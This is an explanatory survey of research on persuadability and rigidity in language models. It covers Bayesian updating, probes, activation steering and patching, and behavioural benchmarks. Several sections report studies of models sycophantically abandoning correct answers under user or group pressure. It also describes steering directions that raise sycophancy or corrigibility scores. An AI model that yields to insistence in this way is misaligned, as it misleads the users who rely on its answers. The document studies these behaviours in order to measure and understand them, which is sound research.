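# Internal representations of persuadability and rigidity in language models

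## What is a second-order disposition, and what would count as a representation of one?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Suppose someone asks two such models for the capital of Australia, and both correctly answer Canberra. The person replies that they are fairly sure it is Sydney. One model repeats Canberra and adds that many people guess Sydney, while the other apologises and switches to Sydney. Before the objection, nobody could have told the two models apart, since both gave the same answer, perhaps with the same probability.

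A first-order disposition is a tendency to say or do a particular thing, such as answering "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. A second-order disposition governs what happens to first-order ones, such as how readily the model gives up that answer when faced with an argument, a document or an insistent user. This second-order disposition may exist inside the model as something a researcher could find, read and change, or it may only be a description of what many separate answers have in common.

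Persuadability and rigidity are the two ends of one scale, which measures how far a model's answer moves in response to a given input that counts against it. Neither end is good in itself. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), a benchmark of how far written arguments shift models' stances on contentious issues, states that its open-mindedness score has no right or wrong absolute value. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief" for the probabilities a model gives when asked for them, and assumes nothing about an inner state behind them. The arithmetic below needs only this sense of the word.

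### The working formula

Probabilities are awkward for measuring movement because they bunch up near 0 and 1. Log-odds avoid this. To get them, divide the probability that an answer is right by the probability that it is wrong, and take the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, and a probability of 0.90 (odds of nine to one) becomes 2.2. On this scale Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns into plain addition, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains. One extra factor gives a formula for persuadability:

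> log-odds after the input = starting belief + evidence weight × strength of the input

The starting belief is the log-odds of the answer before the new input. The strength of the input is the logarithm of how much more likely that input would be if the answer were right than if it were wrong, so it is negative for a counter-argument. The evidence weight is how far the input moves the model's log-odds, as a multiple of that strength. An ideal Bayesian reasoner has an evidence weight of 1, one who ignores the input has 0, and one who overreacts has more than 1. Every model tested in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) moved less than Bayes' theorem prescribes, and the larger and more capable ones came closer to it.

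Suppose a model has a starting belief of 2.2 in log-odds and is given a counter-argument of strength −3, which is about twenty times more likely to turn up if the answer is wrong than if it is right. With an evidence weight of 1, the log-odds fall to −0.8, a probability of 0.31. A researcher then changes something inside the model and repeats the test, and the probability falls only to 0.67. The model has become harder to move, but two different changes could explain this. Halving the evidence weight gives 2.2 − 1.5 = 0.7, and adding 1.5 to the starting belief while leaving the evidence weight alone gives 3.7 − 3 = 0.7. Repeating the test with the same argument cannot separate the two explanations, but testing with other inputs can.

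| Strength of counter-argument | Unchanged model | Evidence weight halved | Starting belief raised by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| −3 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −6 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Only halving the weight the model gives to evidence changes its persuadability. Raising its starting belief makes it surer of this one answer. Giving the model a strong enough argument distinguishes the two changes, as does asking the question with no argument.

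Starting beliefs can also mislead without any intervention. If a model has a starting belief of 6 (probability 0.998) and receives the same argument of −3, its probability drops only to 0.95. It looks almost immovable on the probability scale, but it has the same evidence weight as the model that fell from 0.90 to 0.31. Extreme starting points are common. Triedman and Shmatikov measured each model's stance with no arguments in the prompt, and in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, at least 95 per cent of the answers already fell on one side.

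Researchers usually don't know how strong an argument is. Atwell and colleagues therefore elicit the model's probability for an outcome, and its probabilities for a piece of evidence if the outcome occurs and if it does not. They then compute the posterior that these probabilities imply. The gap between that posterior and the one the model actually states measures faulty updating without an answer key. A real weakness of this method is that it depends on the elicited probabilities being sensible. The alternative is to use evidence whose strength is known by construction, such as coin tosses.

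The formula leaves out how much evidence already supports a belief. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of this evidence with an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a coin's bias. The observer should predict heads with probability 0.5 after one head in two tosses, and also after twenty heads in forty. One further head raises the prediction to 0.60 in the short series but only to 0.51 in the long one. The observer of forty tosses is better informed, so it would be a mistake to call that observer rigid. Li and colleagues call this property the "weight" of a belief and count it in new observations, so a heavier belief is harder to move. In the formula, a higher evidence weight makes a belief easier to move, so "firmness" is a safer name for the property. Firmness describes a single belief, whereas persuadability, if it is a disposition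 of the model, should show up across many beliefs.

Language models do not track firmness well. Li and colleagues gave models either a list of 64 individual tosses or a summary of the counts, which an ideal observer would treat as the same evidence. They picked cases where a model's estimates from the two formats agreed to within 0.02, then added the same sixteen new tosses to both. In five of the six models they ran locally, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, one estimate then changed 1.6 to 2.5 times as much as the other. The larger change sometimes followed the list and sometimes the summary. They explain this by proposing that the models keep no running count of the evidence and work out its amount each time by rereading the text. If so, some of what looks like stubbornness in a model may come from the layout of the prompt.

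### Why a good reasoner has no fixed level

Persuadability has no single best value, because weak evidence should move a belief a little and strong evidence should move it a lot. With an evidence weight of 1, an argument of strength −0.5 lowers the belief of the model in the example from 0.90 to 0.85, and an argument of strength −6 lowers it to 0.02. A model that moved by the same middling amount both times would be too easily swayed by the weak argument and too rigid in response to the strong one.

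People make this mistake. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 participants a card from one of two decks, a green one with more spades or a purple one with more diamonds, and asked which deck it came from. Almost everyone updated in the right direction, but the size of their updates varied too little with the strength of the evidence. They treated very weak signals as if they were twice as strong as they were, and underreacted to strong ones. Sports betting and stock option prices followed the same pattern. Augenblick et al. suggest that people know which way to update but are unsure how far, so they settle near an intermediate amount. A language model that responded the same way to all pushback, however strong the evidence, would make a more extreme version of this mistake.

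The source of the input matters as well. A bare "I think you're wrong" contains no argument, but it may still carry some information, because the user may know something. Atwell and colleagues therefore do not count every shift towards a user's opinion as sycophancy, which is agreeing with or deferring to a user at the expense of accuracy or of the model's own stated view. They put the same question with no opinion attached, with the opinion of an unnamed third party, and with the user's opinion, and they count as sycophantic only the effect that the user's opinion has beyond the third party's. Whether sycophancy made the models' reasoning worse depended on whether they already updated too much or too little, since a model that updates too little can end up closer to the right figure by following a push it had no good reason to follow. Ideally, a model would correct errors when evidence arrives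 and keep correct answers when a user merely insists, which is not possible with a single control that raises or lowers its responsiveness to evidence and insistence together.

### Reading and changing a model from the inside

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the process as a series of additions, in which each layer reads the vector at a token's position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running sum is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and the layers communicate only through it. Attention heads, which are components inside the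 layers, move information from the residual stream at one token to the residual stream at another. When a user objects that the capital is Sydney, attention heads have to move information about that objection to the positions where the model generates its reply.

The numbers in these vectors while the model runs are its activations. Because each layer adds to the vectors, researchers often assume that a property corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that a vector further along the direction has more of the property. This assumption can fail. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) rely on it in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, but they also report that shifting the activations of Phi-4-mini-instruct, a model of about 4 billion parameters, along such directions had no clear effect. The model may store the concept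 non-linearly, or the method may have missed the right direction.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient and adds the results to get a score. A researcher might train one on activations recorded just before a model's second reply, to predict whether the model is about to change its answer. Researchers usually measure a probe's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

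Another way to find a direction is to average the activations on one kind of example and subtract the average on the contrasting kind. The result is a difference-in-means direction. Adding it to the activations while the model runs, in order to change what the model does, is steering. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, combined the two steps into what is now a standard method. They took multiple-choice questions in which one option showed a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the other showed its opposite. They ran the model on each question twice, with the letter of a different option at the end each time, and recorded the residual stream at that letter. Since the two texts differ only in the letter, most of what they share cancels in the subtraction, and averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of the remaining noise.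 During a new conversation they then added the direction at every token after the user's prompt:

> new activation = old activation + multiplier × direction

In their best-known example, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy direction added at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, the model replied that this was a great idea. With the direction subtracted, it explained that such a diet is unhealthy. The measured results for sycophancy were less striking. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the average probability of the sycophantic option was 0.63 without steering and 0.56 with the direction subtracted, but adding the direction also lowered it slightly, to 0.60. For corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept changes to oneself, adding the direction raised the score from 0.57 to 0.83. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out a limit that may partly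 explain the uneven results. The method does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same multiplier can have different effects in different contexts.

The sycophancy pairs contrast agreeing with not agreeing, which is a first-order difference, so a direction built from them could make a model agree more often without changing how it handles evidence.

Activation patching is a way to find which parts of a model cause a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one activation with its saved value. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. The researcher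 then repeats this for other layers and positions. *PatchLens* (2026) describes patching as setting one intermediate variable to the value it would have taken under a different input.

Suppose a model keeps its answer in one conversation and drops it in another. Copying an activation from the first conversation into the second tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore firmness, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that these tests can disagree. If either of two components can produce the behavior alone, disabling one changes nothing, and some models have backup heads that take over part of the work when a researcher disables the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. If one conversation contains a good argument and the other a bad one, a successful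 patch may show where the model registers the argument's quality, not how persuadable the model is.

### Four tests for a representation of persuadability

Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation. One old answer is that it carries information, as smoke carries information about fire, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on this view probes are directly relevant evidence. Harding (2023) proposed stricter criteria, including that the system must use the information to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also requires that a representation help explain behaviour across a range of tasks. Applied to persuadability, these ideas lead to four tests of increasing difficulty.

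The reading test is whether a probe can read the property from activations on new questions. This is difficult because a probe needs contrasting examples, and a model whose persuadability never varied would provide none. Researchers therefore compare occasions when the model changed its answer with occasions when it kept it. But the model usually starts out more confident in the answers it keeps, so a probe can score well by detecting confidence, or by recognising topics on which the model seldom changes its answer. A fair test uses topics absent from the probe's training data and compares cases with similar starting beliefs.

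The control test requires that changing the property changes how the model updates. Researchers can check this with steering and patching. Harding's requirement of use also applies here, because a probe may find a trace that the rest of the network ignores.

To pass the breadth test, a direction must affect persuadability on many topics and for many kinds of input. A direction that makes a model harder to persuade only about Australian cities concerns that topic rather than persuadability in general. If a direction changes how the model responds to users' objections but not to retrieved documents or worked arguments, it is more likely to represent deference to users than persuadability. Several narrow directions might still be useful to engineers, but together they would not be one general disposition.

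The weight test is the hardest, since it requires the intervention to change the evidence weight and not only the answer. As the table above shows, checking this takes the model's answer with no argument and its answers to arguments of at least two strengths, all measured before and after the intervention. Few experiments collect all of these. There is also reason to expect ordinary steering to fail the test, because Bigelow and colleagues fit its effects with a model in which steering shifts only the starting belief.

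A steered answer can also be less firm than an ordinary one. Li and colleagues built a direction from the difference between records of coin tosses with 75 and 25 per cent heads, and added it once, at the end of a record. The prediction changed as if the model had seen the other record. After sixteen new tosses, however, Llama-3.1-8B retained at most 12 per cent of the installed difference and Qwen3-8B at most 24 per cent, compared with 42 and 43 per cent for real records. A neutral passage of the same length left the installed answer in place, so the new evidence had removed it. In Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different architecture, the installed answer lasted about as well as a real one. They also tried to install firmness by adding the difference between records of 64 and 8 tosses to a short record. In Llama-3.1-8B, the short record still counted for only as much as 3 to 5 new observations,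 compared with 17 for the long one, and the result in Qwen3.8-27B was similar. The experiment failed to transfer the firmness of one belief about a coin, but a general setting for persuadability could still exist elsewhere in the network.

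## Do models behave as if they had a stable level of persuadability?

Looking inside a model for its level of persuadability makes sense only if the model behaves as though it has one. If models do behave this way, one that is easily persuaded by one kind of input should be easily persuaded by others, and one that is harder to persuade than its competitors on one topic should be harder to persuade on most topics. Researchers can test both predictions from behaviour alone, even on commercial models whose internals they cannot see.

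### Stubborn and easily swayed at once

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, worked mainly with the open model Gemma 3 12B. They asked it which of two latitudes belonged to a given city and recorded its confidence in each option. A second prompt then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent, had also answered the question. The researchers made up this adviser and set its accuracy and its answer, which was the same as Gemma's, the opposite, or blanked out. They also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer or only "xx" in its place. Replacing the answer hid it from Gemma because a language model, unlike a person, has no memory of an earlier answer beyond the text it is given.

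Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. With opposing advice, these rates rose to 85.0 and 39.2 per cent. Gemma was stubborn when its answer was visible and the advice was blank, never changing its answer and reporting confidence that averaged 0.21 higher than an ideal Bayesian observer's. But when the answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreeing advice moved it only 1.1 times as far.

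Both can be true because they affect different terms of the working formula. Seeing its own answer raises the model's starting belief, and the model then gives opposing advice too much weight. In an ordinary conversation, these two errors partly cancel out. When Gemma could see its answer and received opposing advice, its final confidence was only 0.09 too high on average, so testing it only under those conditions would have made it seem fairly reasonable.

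Advice that is 50 per cent accurate on a question with two options carries no information, so an ideal reasoner would ignore it. With its answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not whenever its initial confidence was below 0.77. For advisers of 60 and 70 per cent accuracy, the threshold rose to 0.92 and 0.96, whereas an ideal reasoner would have switched below 0.60 and 0.70. In log-odds, Gemma's thresholds are 1.2, 2.4 and 3.2, for advice with a strength of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Disagreement by itself therefore seems to have shifted the model by about 1.2, and the shift then grew two to three times as fast as the strength of the advice. Giving the evidence too much weight cannot explain the initial shift of 1.2, because advice with a strength of zero would have no effect at any weight.

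Gemma's tendency to keep a visible answer also depends on the answer's stated source. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the answer came from a different model, the effect disappeared. Gemma changed its mind 33.2 per cent of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. Simple copying does not explain the tendency, because when the researchers replaced Gemma's answer with a wrong one on a trivially easy task, it changed that answer 74.5 per cent of the time.

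Some of this behaviour is stable. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models, also favoured answers they could see they had given. A statistical model fitted to Gemma's answers on general-knowledge questions also predicted Gemma's changes of mind on school mathematics. However, the statistical model needed separate terms for the visible answer, opposing advice and supporting advice, so a single persuadability score for Gemma would have averaged over all three.

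### Arguments, debates and long reading

Advice of stated accuracy is a clean but unusual kind of evidence. Triedman and Shmatikov instead used about a thousand written arguments on 107 disputed issues, taken from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. They call a model open-minded on an issue if two different sets of arguments can lead it to two different stances. To score this, they record the model's usual stance with no arguments, then add arguments that are balanced, three to one in favour of a side, or entirely one-sided. If the model's majority answer flips, the change in the share of answers counts towards the score, with a weight of 3 for balanced arguments, 2 for three to one and 1 for one-sided. The score runs from 0 to 100, and an issue on which the majority never flips adds nothing.

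Five models took the full test and scored between 5.2 (Llama 3.1 405B) and 7.1 (Claude Opus 4). On the ten issues where models disagreed most, nine models scored between 5.7 and 10.6. Grok 3 scored highest, 39 per cent above the median, and the smaller Grok 3 mini scored lowest. Claude Opus 4 showed some consistency, as it was the most open-minded of the five on six of the eleven subject areas. But its lead may be partly due to refusals. It declined to take a position on gun control 83 per cent of the time when the prompt contained no arguments, and adding any arguments, even balanced ones, eliminated the refusals. That changes the shares of answers even if the arguments don't persuade the model.

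More generally, the score is a weak measure of persuadability because it counts only flips. A model that starts out nearly certain scores low even if it gives arguments their full weight. Persuasion also depends on the argument, and those that moved one model tended to move others. The median correlation between models from different families was 0.51, although Gemini 2.0 Flash responded to almost none of the same arguments as the rest. On a few issues, the models moved in the opposite direction to the arguments. For example, one-sided arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B 12 percentage points more favourable to a ban.

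*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the effects of longer exposure. In some experiments, a second model spent ten rounds trying to persuade the first on moral dilemmas and on whether to comply with unsafe requests, using a set technique such as supplying information or appealing to empathy. In others, the model read long political texts and then answered survey questions about politics. Before and after the exposure, the researchers asked the model for its view and separately gave it a task in which its choice of action implied a view. The two can differ, since someone who says they support veganism might still book a restaurant that isn't vegan.

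| Share of cases that shifted (%) | Persuasion: stated view | Persuasion: action | Reading: stated view | Reading: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7 | 43.3 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.2 | 37.8 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

The persuasion columns show results for the information technique, which moved GPT-5's stated views more than any other. GPT-5 was by far the easiest of these four models to persuade, but Claude 4 Sonnet shifted more after reading. The persuasion and reading results are not directly comparable because the topics also differed, and Geng and colleagues attribute Claude's low persuasion figure partly to its refusal of unsafe requests.

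Persuasion changed what GPT-5 said much more often than what it did, while the reverse was true for Claude. The two models differed significantly in how far their stated views shifted, but not in how far their actions did. Stated views mostly changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept drifting as the conversation grew longer. A researcher who finds an internal direction by contrasting stated answers should therefore check whether it has any influence on the model's actions.

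Not all of these shifts came from arguments. Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences in the reading material most relevant to each survey question. Even with 200 sentences missing, Grok 4's stated views shifted in 90 per cent of cases after it read conservative texts, the same rate as with the full texts. The general slant of a long text was apparently enough to shift them. A model can be very sensitive to that slant without being much affected by evidence about the question itself.

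### Setting the level in the prompt

If models have a level of persuadability, a prompt might be able to set it. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, As Sami and colleagues (2025) gave each model a "belief box", a passage in the prompt that lists the beliefs it should hold and how strongly, from 1 to 5. The prompt also assigned a level of open-mindedness from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their equation for belief change is close to the working formula. It multiplies the force of the argument by open-mindedness and adds the result to the old strength of the belief, so open-mindedness corresponds to the evidence weight.

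When shown one argument against an assigned belief on a question of professional ethics, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and GPT-4o-mini all changed the belief more often at higher assigned levels. But the same level had different effects in different models. In debates with one to four opponents, all at level 5, Phi-4 changed its belief in 31 to 47 per cent of cases, Llama 3.3 in 8 to 15 per cent and GPT-4o-mini in less than 1 per cent. Phi-4 tended to change its belief more often when it faced more opponents, while Llama 3.3 tended to do so less often. A personality questionnaire also predicted these differences poorly. At levels 4 and 5, Llama 3.3 scored as more open-minded than Phi-4 but changed its beliefs less often.

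GPT-4o-mini's immobility is surprising, because it was the second most open-minded of the nine models that Triedman and Shmatikov tested on their most disputed issues. In their experiment, the model read other people's arguments, and the text contained no view of its own. In the experiment where it didn't move, the prompt assigned it a belief at full strength, with instructions to defend it. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that a commitment already in the text could explain the difference, although nobody has tested this directly.

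It is also unclear what the prompt changed. Bilgin and colleagues had the models read a description of how open-minded they were and then report their new belief strengths. A model could do this well by playing an open-minded character, without changing how it weighs arguments. To distinguish role-playing from a change in how the model weighs arguments, the researchers would have had to vary argument strength at each level of open-mindedness.

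Other personality instructions give similarly mixed results. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), a study of role-playing in 13 small open models, found that more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine of them. The correlation between a character's agreeableness and its sycophancy was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B. Qwen 3 0.6B was sycophantic every time, whatever character it played. A prompt can raise or lower deference in many models, but the models start at different levels and a few move in the opposite direction from the one expected.

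### The same models under different pressures

The most direct test of a general trait is to put the same models under several kinds of pressure and see whether the same ones give way. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, did this with 15 models and two kinds of pressure: a single user who speaks with authority, and three other agents who all give the same wrong answer. Models that yielded more to the user also yielded more to the group, with a correlation of about 0.56, so the rate under one pressure accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation under the other.

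This relationship is better described as moderate, though Zhang and Chen call it strong and conclude that one susceptibility lies behind both behaviours. Both tests also used the same pool of questions, so a model that was unsure of the answers would have yielded more in both, even if it gave social pressure no unusual weight. A model that resists one pressure may still yield to the other. Zhang and Chen describe Qwen2.5-7B as relatively robust, but under aggressive group pressure its estimated chance of adopting the wrong answer stayed above 60 per cent even when it had been almost certain of the right one.

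*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, October 2026), a larger comparison, put 200 questions to eight recent models, each from a different developer, with extended reasoning switched off. After the model's first reply, a scripted user pushed a wrong answer or an opinion three times. The user either just repeated it or also applied one of twelve other kinds of pressure, such as claimed expertise, a false dilemma or a show of despair. A model counted as yielding if it endorsed the user's answer at the end but not at the start.

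The kind of pressure made little difference. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0 per cent of conversations, and the other twelve kinds in 9 to 17 per cent. The type of question mattered far more. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the results and measured how much its fit, 0.523 in total, fell when they left out each factor. It fell by 0.485 without the type of question, by 0.139 without the identity of the language model, and by 0.009 without the kind of pressure. The 0.139 includes cases where a language model gives way on one type of question and holds firm on another, so constant differences between language models would explain less than that.

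| Yielding rate (%) | Simple facts | Hard logic puzzles | Unknowable quantities | Contested policy | Personal choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1.0 | 57.8 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 94.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.1 | 55.3 | 24.6 | 51.4 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.7 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 94.7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3.6 | 35.9 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 2.3 | 99.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 38.6 |
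| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 12.5 | 0.7 | 16.8 | 91.0 |

Rank correlations between these rates show how well a model's rank on one type of question predicts its rank on another, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation is 0.88 between simple facts and hard puzzles, 0.60 between hard puzzles and personal choices, 0.43 between contested policy and personal choices, and 0.13 between unknowable quantities and contested policy. All ten pairs of question types are positively correlated, with an average of 0.52, as one would expect from a weak general tendency. But with only eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only one of the ten does.

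Much of the agreement comes from the models with the lowest and highest rates. Grok 4.3 has the lowest rate in four of the five columns, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the highest or second highest in all of them. The order of the other models varies greatly between columns. Gemini 3 Flash accepted the user's made-up figure for an unknowable quantity more often than any other model, but almost never took the user's side on contested policy. Yang and colleagues attribute such differences to each developer's training, which may have taught a model to stay neutral in politics more firmly than to admit that something is unknown.

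The highest correlation may have little to do with persuadability. Models gave way in 35.5 per cent of conversations about hard puzzles they could not reliably solve, and in 3.5 per cent of those about hard puzzles they could. A model that is better at puzzles and knows more facts will be harder to persuade on both, because its starting beliefs are stronger. When Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were rerun with maximum reasoning, neither gave way on any puzzle. On personal choices, which have no correct answer to work out, reasoning lowered Claude's rate from 44 to 25 per cent and left GPT-5.6 Luna's at about 90 per cent.

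Even without a special reasoning mode, how much a model can write before giving its final answer can affect how persuadable it seems. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, varied this limit after challenging small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the models had to answer at once, OLMo-2 7B never changed its answer, while Qwen3-4B gave up 6 per cent of its correct answers. With up to 1,024 tokens to reply, OLMo gave up 20 per cent and Qwen 14 per cent, making OLMo seem the more persuadable of the two. The longer limit also helped Qwen correct 43 per cent of its wrong answers after the challenge, up from 12 per cent with 96 tokens. A measure that only counts changed answers would treat this improvement as greater persuadability, which is one reason why *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines unsupported yielding and rational updating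 separately.

Models can also differ in which kinds of pushback work best on them. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reported that kinds of pushback ranked in opposite orders of effectiveness on two small models. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, confirmed this contrast between model families in larger models but, for the smallest Llama, traced it to wording.

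On this evidence, each model has its own profile of persuadability, with at most a weak general tendency to be persuadable or firm. Such a tendency would explain why Grok 4.3 is firm almost everywhere, but it would not reliably predict how most models behave on a new type of question. There is better evidence for several narrower dispositions: keeping an answer the model can see it gave, being swayed by disagreement that carries no information, and a trained reluctance to take sides or accept made-up figures. Each could have its own mechanism inside the model, and there is no reason yet to expect that changing one will change the others.

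## Is there an internal setting for trusting the context over memory?

One simple way to test persuadability is to give a model a document that contradicts what it learned in training. Suppose you tell a model that the capital of France is London and then ask it for the capital. It can answer London, from the context, or Paris, from memory, meaning what its weights retain from training. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. The source the model should follow depends on the task. A model summarising a newspaper article should stick to the article even where it is wrong, but a model criticising the article should draw on what it already knows.

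The clearest evidence that models have an internal setting for trusting the context over memory comes from Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They found a single direction in Llama 3.1 8B that switches the model between answering from the context and answering from memory on many questions.

### Finding the direction

Each test item consisted of a question and a context, which was a short paragraph of false claims. Across all items, the claims covered 23 kinds of fact, such as capital cities and the makers of products. Each item came in two versions, one with an instruction to consider only the context and one with an instruction to ignore it. The rest of the text was identical, so any difference in the model's activations had to come from the instruction.

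A model got credit for an item only if it answered both versions correctly, with London when told to use the context and Paris when told to ignore it. On this measure, called pair accuracy, a model that always follows the context or always ignores it scores zero. After fine-tuning (further training) on 2,048 examples, the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Gemma 2 9B scored between 85 and 95 per cent. Without fine-tuning, Llama scored about 88 per cent when the prompt contained ten worked examples.

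Minder and colleagues reasoned that a model must do at least three things to succeed: retrieve an answer from memory, retrieve one from the context, and decide which to give. To locate the decision, they patched activations between the two versions of each item in the fine-tuned Llama. They copied only the attention outputs at the last token and searched for a small range of layers that would change the answer. Patching layers 12 to 16, out of 32, was enough to switch it in either direction. But the context's answer did not become likely until after layer 24, and the model could not produce either answer without that layer. The model therefore seems to choose a source first and load the answer from the context later.

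They then looked for one direction in the residual stream after layer 16 that carried the decision. A training procedure adjusted the direction, but not the model, until swapping the values along it between the two versions of an item also swapped the answers. With the direction in hand, they could delete the instruction from the prompt and set the value themselves:

> new activation = old activation − its component along the direction + setting × direction

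This replaces the old value, whereas ordinary steering adds to it. A setting of 6 stood for "use the context" and −6 for "use memory". With these two settings and no written instruction, the fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83 per cent, compared with 95 per cent with the instruction.

The same direction also worked in versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had not been fine-tuned on the task. The ordinary instruction-following version reached 73 per cent, well above its score with written instructions. The base version, which was not trained to follow instructions, scored 0 per cent when given only the question and context, but with ten examples in the prompt it did better than the steered fine-tuned model. These results make it unlikely that fine-tuning created the direction. The intervention did little in a fine-tuned base model, perhaps because its weights were furthest from those of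 the model in which the researchers found the direction.

Minder and colleagues also checked whether the models set this value themselves. For each version of Llama, they measured the gap between the average value along the direction when the model was told to use the context and the average when it was told to ignore it. Versions with a larger gap did better at the task, with a correlation of 0.908. The correlations for Gemma and Mistral, each with its own direction, were above 0.87. Together with the interventions, the correlation suggests that a capable model encodes the instruction as a value along this direction and then uses that value to produce its answer, although fine-tuning could in principle have improved accuracy and widened the gap independently.

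### A choice of source, set by the task

The direction meets the basic requirement for a second-order disposition because it does not represent any particular answer. Setting it to 6 makes the model answer "London" to one prompt and state a false citizenship in response to another. The direction also worked on questions that needed an extra step of inference and on arithmetic problems where the context redefined a number. But the models did better when they could copy the answer from the context than when the context changed only one step of the calculation.

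It is less clear that the direction represents persuadability. Each question had two candidate answers of a word or so, and the contexts asserted falsehoods without arguing for them, unlike the persuasive passages that other researchers have added to multiple-choice questions. The experiment did not vary the quality of the evidence, so a model that accepted good and bad sources alike could have scored perfectly. The explicit instructions are also a problem, because the direction may encode what the model has been told to do, not how much it trusts the text. Similarly, a pupil told to answer "according to the passage" may write London without believing it.

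Instructions of this kind have a very large effect on current models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) starts from two earlier studies that seem to contradict each other. In one, models kept their trained answers about 47 per cent of the time, and in the other they followed the document about 96 per cent of the time. The proposed explanation is that researchers have mixed up three situations, or regimes. When a model only reads one document, the quality of the document matters most. When it has already given its own answer, how well it has learned the fact matters most. When the task specifies a source, that instruction outweighs everything else.

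Jeripity Venkata tested this framework by giving five models factual questions, such as who directed a film, along with a sentence stating a wrong answer. The last two columns of the table come from a subset of 100 questions.

| Answers that followed the document (%) | Document alone | After the model gave its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
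| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 100 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 100 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 100 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 100 | 71 |

Gemini would seem the most persuadable of the five models from the second column alone, but it rejected most documents of the same kind when the instruction changed. DeepSeek resisted the document more after giving its own answer than when told to rely on its own knowledge, and the other four did the reverse. The instruction to rely on its own knowledge also included a warning that the document might contain errors, so part of the drop in acceptance may be a reasonable response to that warning.

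How well a model knew the fact still mattered. After giving its own answer, Llama switched to the document's answer 85 per cent of the time for obscure subjects and 54 per cent for famous ones, which is consistent with its having stronger starting beliefs about famous subjects. The earlier answer also had to appear as the model's own turn in the conversation. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98 per cent of the time when the prompt merely told it what it had previously said, compared with 84 per cent after it had actually given the answer. Kumaran and colleagues similarly found that Gemma defended a visible answer only if it took the answer to be its own.

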